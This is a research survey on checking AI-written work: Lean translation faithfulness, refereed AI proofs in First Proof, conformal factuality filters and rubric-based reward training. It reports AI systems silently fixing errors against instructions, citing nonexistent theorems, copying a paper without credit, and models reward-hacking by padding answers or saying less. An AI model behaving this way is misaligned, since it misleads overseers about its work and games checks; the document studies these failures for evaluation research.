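The four systems trained specifically for translation often made silent corrections. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, had the highest rate of silent correction on the three hardest of the four problem sets. Cornish and colleagues suggest the cause is that developers train these systems to produce statements that can be proved. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made far fewer silent corrections.

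The test detects only some unfaithful translations, because a system that translated every correct step into "0 = 0" and every wrong one into "0 = 1" would get a perfect score.

Silent correction also happens with errors that people make naturally. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, built a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step and marks each verified step green. They studied 23 sessions with students from a linear algebra course, and experts compared each step with its translation:

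| Student's step | Steps | Unfaithful translations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 (1.7%) |
| Incorrect | 117 | 22 (18.8%) |

In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, so the dimensions didn't match. Lean can't compile a product of mismatched matrices, so the program kept revising the statement until it compiled. This fixed the student's mistake, although the program's instructions were to preserve the student's meaning, including any errors.

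If the aim is to find errors, the rate of unfaithful translation that matters is the one for incorrect steps. Lean won't verify a wrong step that has been translated faithfully, so nearly every false acceptance must come from an unfaithful translation. If the rate for incorrect steps also held for a research paper with one wrong step, the checker could miss that step almost one time in five. An evaluator who looked only at the overall rate, 40 unfaithful translations in 1,155 steps (3.5%), might wrongly think the tool safe.

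The repairs an AI system makes while formalizing a text do much less harm when someone only wants to know whether a theorem is true. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) separates two tasks. In the first, the formal statement is fixed and known to be right, and the system may use any proof that Lean accepts. In the second, it has to translate the written text itself, including every argument. A system that fixes a gap in the text succeeds at the first task but fails at the second.

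### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language so that people can check it. LeanSide does this for each Lean statement, using a model that hasn't seen the student's proof. In 11 of the 87 revisions that Guo and colleagues studied, students found their own mistake because the resulting text differed from what they had written. In three cases they missed an unfaithful translation, usually because the step was marked green and they were working on the steps that weren't.

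Mohammad and Sheikh automate a similar comparison. A language model lists statements that should follow from the original theorem, or that should imply it, and Lean tests whether the translation has the same relationships. For example, the extreme value theorem immediately implies that f has an upper bound on K, but version C doesn't. This method caught 89.6% of the unfaithful statements in a set of artificially altered ones, with about 3% false alarms. An AI judge caught 63.3%, and testing whether the statement could be proved caught 41.2%.

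However, the method has a logical weakness, because a true statement follows from any assumption. Version C therefore technically implies everything that the extreme value theorem does. In practice, the test seems to depend on giving Lean only 30 seconds, which is often too short to prove a consequence from scratch. In a similar test of whether two translations are equivalent, Zhang and colleagues require each proof to use the statement it starts from.

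When Mohammad and Sheikh used their score to choose among four candidate translations and to prompt repairs, the share of unfaithful translations fell from 19.4% to 10.3%. They recommend the method for deciding what experts should read first, not for replacing them.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, use a faithfulness score to decide whether a Lean result should count at all. Their system looks for the first error in a written proof. It splits the proof into small steps, translates the suspicious ones, and has a language model rate from 0 to 1 how well each translation preserves the assumptions (P), the conclusion (C) and the overall meaning (H). The score is

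√(P × C) × H

so a translation that keeps every assumption but gets the conclusion badly wrong (P = 1, C = 0.25, H = 0.8) scores only 0.4. If the score stays too low after revisions, the system treats the Lean result as inconclusive.

They tested this on 350 olympiad-style problems with AI-written proofs, using GPT-5.4:

| Method | Correct verdict or correct first error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reads the proof and decides | 72.3% |
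| Small steps, no Lean | 73.4% |
| Small steps and Lean, with a looser faithfulness check | 70.9% |
| Small steps and Lean, with the full faithfulness check | 81.4% |

With the looser check, Lean did not help and may have hurt slightly. Its evidence became useful only once the system discarded results about the wrong statement. A language model does the faithfulness check, so the final verdict is less certain than Lean's verdict on a proof.

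### Formalizing mathematics well

After OpenAI's release, some AI enthusiasts called for formalizing all of mathematics as quickly as possible. Seven mathematicians and Lean developers responded on Buzzard's blog with *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They support the goal and expect AI to do much of the work, but argue that a bad formalization is worse than none.

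Many of the written and formal versions in OpenAI's release reportedly differ in subtle or significant ways. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Buzzard's later remark that he has no reason to expect the statements to fail, because two versions can prove the same theorem with different arguments. But a reader can't use the Lean code to clear up a confusing passage if the code follows a different argument.

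They also think correctness alone is worth little when nobody doubted the theorem. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results about packing spheres in higher dimensions, which another team was already working on. That team tried to clean up the AI-written code but found it easier to start again, still with plenty of help from AI.

Avigad and colleagues instead want a large, high-quality library of formal mathematics that people and AI systems can both build on. Such a library would also make faithfulness easier to check. If experts had already vetted the definitions of the simple groups, a mathematician could read the statement of the classification theorem in a few lines, as with the zeta function.

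## Referees reading whole proofs in First Proof

A specialist has to read any proof written in ordinary prose, with no Lean code. First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, organizes this kind of reading to test AI systems. In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research, invited anyone to try AI systems on them, and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. They had no formal grading scheme, and some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. For the second batch, in June, the organizers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 referees.

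### Ten problems and 39 solutions

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. Four AI systems had 24 hours to solve them without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call chatbots many times and have them check one another's work. Because of a technical fault, one harness, ProofCouncil, had no solution to problem 6, which left 39 solutions.

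Each solution got an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, so the referees didn't know which system had written it. Two or three specialists in the problem's field read it and chose one of four grades:

- Essentially flawless, if their only objections were stylistic
- Minor revisions, if it had a few errors that were easy to correct
- Major revisions, if fixing a flaw would take significant work
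- Reject, if they saw no clear way to save the strategy

The organizers added two rules for borderline cases. An error counted as minor only if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without a second review. A correct, comprehensible proof had to get at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. The editors then read the reports and gave each solution one verdict. The first two grades counted as a pass.

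| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one pass. ProofCouncil passed six and cost 27 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which passed five. ProofCouncil would probably have passed problem 6 too, since its main model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, solved it flawlessly. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, said the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*).

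### Missing steps

The referees often found that a solution covered the routine steps carefully and gave little or no argument for the hardest one. ChatGPT's solution to problem 8 was clear until its most important step, where it had only a vague paragraph appealing to standard arguments, which the referees knew weren't enough.

A claim-by-claim check could catch this gap if the verifier asked whether the text proves each step, rather than whether the step sounds true. Lean would also reject the unproved step if someone had translated it faithfully. But averaging over all the steps would hide the gap, and adding trivial steps would raise the score, as padding does in biographies.

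In ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1, by contrast, one referee found a summary of the strategy misleading or even false. A verifier would probably flag the summary, but the referee still rated the solution essentially flawless because nothing in the proof depended on it.

Some errors are easy to find by checking one claim at a time. Momus began its solution to problem 4, about maps between four-dimensional boxes, with two inequalities. Scaling every edge of the boxes by c multiplies the left side of each inequality by c⁴ and the right side by c⁵. The inequalities therefore can't hold at every size, and a program could detect this by testing a few numbers, without the rest of the proof.

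### Wrong citations

The referees reported missing or incorrect citations in more than half of the solutions. The most blatant case was in ChatGPT's solution to problem 4, a problem contributed by Larry Guth of MIT. The solution quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. The paper contains no such statement. All three referees noticed the error, but a verifier could also have caught it by opening the paper.

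Two solutions to problem 3, from ChatGPT and the UCLA harness, relied on lemmas that their cited sources don't seem to contain. A citation check would show only that these lemmas were unsupported. The referees also built a counterexample to one of the UCLA lemmas, and they pointed out that a slight variation of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would settle an open conjecture, so its missing proof was unlikely to be routine.

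The hardest citation error to spot was in ChatGPT's solution to problem 5. The cited theorem establishes a property from almost every starting point, meaning that the exceptions have probability zero, but the proof needs the property to hold from every starting point. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error. It resembles the near-misses in cardiology, where a claim and its source differed by one digit. A verifier could catch it by comparing the exact wording, but that also requires knowing that "almost every" is a technical term and that the difference matters here.

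### Borrowed ideas and new ones

Problem 2 is a variation on a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem, had answered in a recent paper. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof. ProofCouncil followed the paper line by line in places, even reusing the labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. The UCLA solution cited two older authors but not Schwartz. One referee, evidently Schwartz, called this "pretty shocking".

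All three solutions passed with minor revisions because the mathematics was right. A claim-by-claim check would pass them too, because the problem is copying rather than false claims. Plagiarism software might find the copied phrases if it had the paper, but a proof can also borrow an idea in different words, and a referee who knows the field recognizes it.

ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5 impressed the referees most. The problem asks whether a randomly moving curve that gets an extra push wherever its height is zero can settle into more than one long-run pattern. The contributors had written in advance that several classical methods fail because the push is too irregular, so they used newer ones to prove that there is at most one pattern. ProofCouncil found an estimate showing that the push has a small enough effect for a classical argument to work. This also gave a somewhat stronger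 intermediate result than the contributors had. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless.

A verifier could confirm every step of this proof without detecting that it was new. A judge that split the contributors' proof into steps and looked for each of them in this one would do worse, because this proof takes a different route and the judge would count each missing step as an omission.

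Problem 3 shows this more clearly. Several coins have weights that add up to 1, and each lands heads with probability p. For which p is the probability at least p that the coins showing heads have a total weight of at least p? Nobody has a complete answer. The contributors proved that this holds for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, using a link to an old conjecture. ProofCouncil missed the link and did not prove their main result, but it proved the statement for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for 2/k for every whole number k from 6 up. The second family seems to be new. All three referees recommended minor revisions. A grader using a checklist based on the contributors' solution would have marked the main result missing and had no item for the new family.

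Referees also commented on how the proofs read. They agreed that the UCLA solution to problem 7 was correct but not publishable. It used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it, an omission that a program could detect. The harness's solution to problem 6 was mathematically flawless, but one referee warned that its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated that the proof was hard to check line by line. A splitter would probably have trouble with it for the same reason.

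### A disputed solution

The referees disagreed most openly about ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8, which is about matroids. A matroid is an abstract version of a set of vectors that records only which vectors are independent, and its flats correspond to the subspaces that the vectors span. The problem is whether a rule that reverses the order of the flats, and returns every flat to itself when applied twice, extends to a much larger family of geometric objects built from the matroid.

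The contributors, Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, divided the work into three steps: realizing that the answer is yes, constructing the extended rule, and verifying that it always produces an object of the right kind. They gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 60% to 70% chance of completing the first two steps and a 40% to 50% chance of completing the third.

ProofCouncil's argument depends on the claim that one of its equations describes a particular kind of nested family of matroids. The solution presents this as a known fact and cites two sources. One proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The general fact isn't in the literature.

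Up to this point, a good citation checker could have done the referees' work, although it might have accepted the special case. But the grade depended on whether anyone could fill the gap, and the referees spent a long time trying. They came to believe that the fact is probably true and found some ideas for proving it, but agreed that a proof would take substantial work. That left them divided between "major revisions" and "reject", and the editors chose "reject".

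The UCLA solution to the same problem had major gaps or incomprehensible explanations in two lemmas, and both its referees recommended major revisions. It still got a higher grade than the solution with one major gap, though a count of unsupported claims would have ranked it lower.

### How often the referees disagreed

The editors' summaries describe a split over the grade for only two of the 39 solutions. One is the solution above, and the other is ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1, which one referee rated essentially flawless and the other sent back for minor revisions. The editors chose the lower grade both times. For 21 solutions, the summaries report that all the referees who made a recommendation agreed. They are less explicit about the rest, so there may have been more splits.

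The referees agreed more than the physicians and fact-checkers in earlier sections, but some of that agreement was easy to reach. Momus wrote nearly half of the rejected solutions, several of which were openly incomplete or were attempts to prove something false. The referees also worked in the same building and could ask each other to clarify the mathematics, although the organizers told them to make their own judgments.

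Agreement doesn't show how many errors the referees missed. Schroter and colleagues planted errors in the papers they sent to medical reviewers, but nobody did this with these proofs, so we don't know how often the referees accepted incorrect ones.

### The cost of reading

The 30 referees met at Harvard for two days. That is 60 days of specialists' time, or about a day and a half per solution, for proofs of at most 12 pages. It doesn't include the work of the editors, who finished three days later, or the three months spent collecting the problems and refereeing the human solutions. Running all four AI systems cost about $9,100.

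At the same rate, refereeing the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October would take about 1,100 days of specialists' time. The actual time would probably be longer, because First Proof's referees could compare each solution with a human one, whereas open problems have no human solution yet.

### The third batch

The third batch followed in October 2026, with ten new problems and proofs of up to 12 pages. Thirty reviewers again met for two days, but this time they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately instead of giving a single grade. Separate scores remove an ambiguity in the June grades, where "minor revisions" could mean either a small mathematical error or a correct proof full of uncredited ideas.

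Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a blank answer scored 0. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting an answer raises the expected score only when the answer is more likely right than wrong. A solution counted as correct if its referees gave it at least 0.5 on average. The table combines the scores in *From Solvers to Research* (2026) with the list of models in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

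| System | Main model | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 |

Every problem was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra produced seven correct solutions in a run that cost $36, and that ProofCouncil's cost fell to $1,888. MerLean did worse than the model it was built on, so a harness doesn't always help. Siege left five problems blank, but only three of its five answers were correct, so declining to answer didn't make its remaining answers more reliable than GPT-6 Astra's.

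First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. For ProofCouncil, this seems to count problem 6 as solved in June, since its published passes rose by three, from six to nine. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Even so, the new results largely overturn June's, when every system failed on the same three problems.

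Citations and writing improved less. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Nine of ProofCouncil's ten solutions were correct, but about a third had a negative average score for exposition.

Developers can now test new systems on these problems without referees. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) did this with a harness called Ansatz, using a language model to compare its results with the published answers. The paper says that this grading only compares statements and doesn't involve reviewing the proofs. When a problem gives the statement to prove, the comparison reveals very little. ChatGPT's solution to Guth's problem would have passed, because the theorem it invented led to the right conclusion.

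## Using claim-level scores to filter and train models

The checks described so far measure finished answers. Developers also use claim-level scores to change answers, either by deleting doubtful claims or by training a model to score higher. A score that measures answers well can still work poorly for both uses, because a filter can meet its target by deleting nearly everything, and a model can learn to raise its score without writing better answers.

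### Choosing a threshold

The simplest filter deletes every claim that scores below a threshold. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) describe a way to choose that threshold so that it limits how often an answer retains an error. They call the method conformal factuality, and it has five steps:

1. Collect answers to n questions and have someone label each claim as supported or not.
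2. Have a program give every claim a confidence score without seeing the labels.
3. For each answer, record V, the highest score that any of its unsupported claims received. (If it has none, V is minus infinity.)
4. Sort the n values of V from lowest to highest and use the k-th as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the error rate the developer will tolerate.
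5. In new answers, keep only the claims that score above the threshold.

The result is a guarantee for new answers:

P(every claim kept is supported) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose a developer has nine labelled answers with V values of 0.12, 0.25, 0.31, 0.38, 0.46, 0.52, 0.60, 0.71 and 0.83, and tolerates errors in 20% of answers. Then k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is the eighth value, 0.71. If a new answer has claims that score 0.90, 0.78, 0.64 and 0.35, the reader sees only the first two.

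This works because the new answer's V is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth when placed among the other nine. The answer retains an error only if its V ranks ninth or tenth, which has a 20% chance of happening. For a 90% target, the threshold rises to 0.83 and the reader sees one claim. For a 95% target, k is 10, but there are only nine values, so the filter must delete every claim.

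Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4. They scored each claim by having GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counting how many contained the claim. Filtering raised the share of biographies without an error from about 25% to about 80%, but it deleted around half of the claims. In a biography of the journalist Michael Valpy, it removed his date of birth and award nominations but kept the outline of his career. On mathematics problems, filtering raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and deleted only about 10% of the claims.

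Bouchard and colleagues compared many scores of this kind, which need no outside source. One of the simplest did at least as well as the more elaborate ones. It averages the probability that each of several sampled answers implies the claim. They found that filtering with such scores made long answers considerably more accurate. But these scores miss any false fact that the model repeats in every sample.

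### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the labelled ones, in the sense that every ordering of the combined set is equally likely. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that the guarantee failed when the questions changed or distracting material was present. A hospital that set its threshold using labelled answers about common illnesses therefore couldn't rely on it for rare ones.

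Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all questions. A filter with a 90% target could fail on 5% of questions about colds and 40% of questions about heart drugs, if questions about heart drugs are uncommon. The guarantee also depends on the labels, because the threshold does not correct for false claims that a specialist or a model labelled as supported.

A filter can only delete claims, so it can't add a missing warning, and it may remove an existing one. If the caution about potassium tablets in the Arvexin example scored below the threshold, the filter would delete it and make a safe answer dangerous, but the answer would still count as fully supported.

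### The cost in true claims

In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (September 2026), Rehman and Yeh tested the method on a system that searches up to three times, using what it has found to write the next query. They took 60 questions from each of three test sets and split them in half at random 100 times, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported, depending on the model and test set. With filtering set to a 95% target, 96% to 97% were fully supported.

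The filter met its target largely by returning nothing, because an empty answer counts as fully supported. At the 95% target, only 10% to 51% of answers had any claims left, and the filter kept 4% to 31% of all claims. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Test set | Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers with claims left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80% | 64.6% | 44.7% | 70.3% |
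| Natural Questions | 95% | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| HotpotQA | 80% | 79.8% | 53.4% | 76.9% |
| HotpotQA | 95% | 10.8% | 5.2% | 78.5% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 92.6% | 81.4% | 80.7% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |

On Natural Questions, raising the target from 80% to 95% eliminated most of the answers and barely improved the rest. This is probably because the score multiplies a passage's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim. This score shows whether a claim is on the right subject but hardly helps detect near-misses such as a wrong date. The small sample also matters, because with 30 labelled answers and a 95% target, k is 30, so the worst labelled answer sets the threshold.

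Filtering still removed most of the supported claims when the test used a newer model. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (October 2026) repeated the test with GPT-6 Luna, which decided for itself whether to search again. On Natural Questions with a 95% target, 17% of answers had any claims left after filtering, and 89% of those answers were fully supported, up from 65% without filtering. Out of every 100 claims, roughly 76 were supported. The filter kept about 11 claims, of which 10 were supported, so it removed about 66 supported claims and 23 unsupported ones.

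Language models supplied the labels in both studies, so even these figures reflect a model's judgment of whether claims are supported. Better scores would reduce the drawback, and they needn't take much computation. Chen and colleagues found that small programs trained to judge whether one text implies another matched or beat language models that rated their confidence in each claim, while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

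### Training on factual precision

A developer can also use the scores in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. If the reward is factual precision, the model can easily raise it by saying less or by saying true things that don't answer the question.

Suppose someone asks what the fictional astronomer Ana Reis discovered. Answer A names two comets and describes when and how she found them. It makes 12 claims, and 10 are supported. Answer B reads, "Ana Reis was an astronomer. Astronomers study the sky. Many of them use telescopes. Comets contain ice." All four of its claims are supported, so its precision is 100%, compared with 83% for answer A. Answer B therefore earns the higher reward, even though it doesn't say what she discovered.

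Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, met a real case of this. Asked who Leon Wildes is, their model replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They therefore designed a reward with three terms:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

T is the number of claims and F is the number supported. The first term is therefore precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second term rewards detail. In the third term, B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer over a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses the weights λ and μ.

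With precision alone, answer A earns 10/13, or 0.77, and answer B earns 4/5, or 0.80. If μ is 0.1 and the judge prefers only answer A, its reward rises to 0.87 and it wins. The detail term is riskier. If answer B grew to 30 true sentences about astronomy, its first term would be 0.97, and the detail term would reward the padding again. (In a case this extreme, a relevance bonus of 0.1 would be too small to put answer A ahead.)

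They trained Llama 3.1 8B with different versions of this reward, using a faster version of VeriScore to count the claims. The table gives averages over six test sets. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
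| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0, so these answers didn't become less detailed, but GPT-4o judged them worse, apparently because some of the facts were irrelevant. Adding the detail term gave the highest precision but the worst answers. The chosen model was trained on only precision and relevance. Its share of unsupported claims fell from 55.0% to 31.9%, it gave 23% more supported claims, and GPT-4o slightly preferred its answers.

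The precision score is a poor guide to helpfulness. An older method, which learns from pairs of answers with high and low precision, reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the chosen model, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time.

No person judged these answers because of the cost. VeriScore also supplied both the training reward and the final score, although with different underlying models, so some of the gain in precision may come from its errors.

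### Rubric rewards in medicine

In specialist fields, developers more often train models on rubrics written for each question, using the share of points earned as the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model this way on medical questions and compared its answers with the original model's. Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but the same kind of judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%.

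The judges were a panel of three leading language models. On a seven-point scale, their ratings rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The declines occurred even though the training verifier agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria. Results were worse with GPT-4o-mini, a weak verifier. All three judges rejected 39% of the criteria newly earned under it early in training and 65% by the end.

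Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics are at fault, since 90.2% of the weight rewards an answer for containing something. Listing the facts a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated. The trained model met more of the criteria for including things (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of those for accuracy and for leaving things out (49.6%, down from 51.6%).

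*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to how the points are added up. In its experiments, training raised a small model's score on detailed medical rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physician-written criteria, which ask whether the answer makes the right decision for the specific patient. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

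When the reward is a sum of points, a model can make up for a missed emergency referral with easy advice, such as a reminder to drink water. The researchers showed this by editing the original model's answers. Naming an extra rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

They then grouped the criteria, without changing the wording, so that a group earned points only if the answer met all of its criteria. The score on the physicians' criteria recovered from 26.0 to 34.9. Having the judge give one overall score for the whole checklist worked about as well (36.7), while making the answers 42% shorter hardly helped (27.1). All these scores are far below the untrained model's 54.1. Training on example answers, without a rubric reward, raised the score to 66.3.

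*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found a related pattern in medicine, science and general conversation. As a model's total rubric score rises, its scores on some aspects of quality steadily fall, so a developer who tracks only the total will miss the decline.

None of these studies had clinicians judge the trained models' whole answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, physicians wrote the criteria, but a language model used them to grade the answers. The losses appear with judge models from different developers, so they are probably real, but clinicians might disagree about their size.

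### A gain that experts confirmed

The best evidence from experts is in machine learning. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. A language model extracted research goals and ten-item rubrics from published papers, and a frozen copy of the original model graded each plan. Then 25 experts compared the trained and original models' plans for 100 goals. Three experts read each pair, with 45 minutes per comparison.

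The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons, and its average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The gain in the rubric score therefore survived a judgment of the whole plan, though not on every aspect:

| Question for the experts | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
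| Which investigates the question more thoroughly? | 72.5% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

As in medicine, the trained model added too much, but here the additions were worth it on balance. One reason may be that extra checks help a research plan more than extra advice helps a worried parent. The reward was also harder to exploit. A rubric item counted only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws, and the model lost points if its plan exceeded 750 words.

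The experts judged written plans that nobody carried out. Goel and colleagues also trained a model on medical research goals, but only language models graded its plans.

Two other studies offer weaker support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trained a model to write research reports, using rubrics based on evidence. Three people compared each of 30 reports with one from a similar rival model, without knowing which model wrote which report. They preferred the new model on all three measures, most clearly on factual support. Because the comparison was with a rival, it doesn't show how much training improved the original model. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained a model to rewrite search queries and found that the gains held up with two language-model judges that had no rubric.

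### When to stop training

Some of the damage comes from training for too long. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, scores from the model's own grader kept rising, but after about 120 steps they no longer matched the judgments of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100 for the expert study.

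Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no stronger judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the verifier's score kept rising almost to the end.

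Even if training stops at the peak, the answers may be no better than the original model's. In the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on the physicians' criteria had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 after 50 steps. Goel and colleagues' panel of models agreed with the experts more often than chance, but the kappa was only 0.30. Such a panel can help a developer choose which version to keep, but it is a poor predictor of whether an expert would approve of a particular plan.
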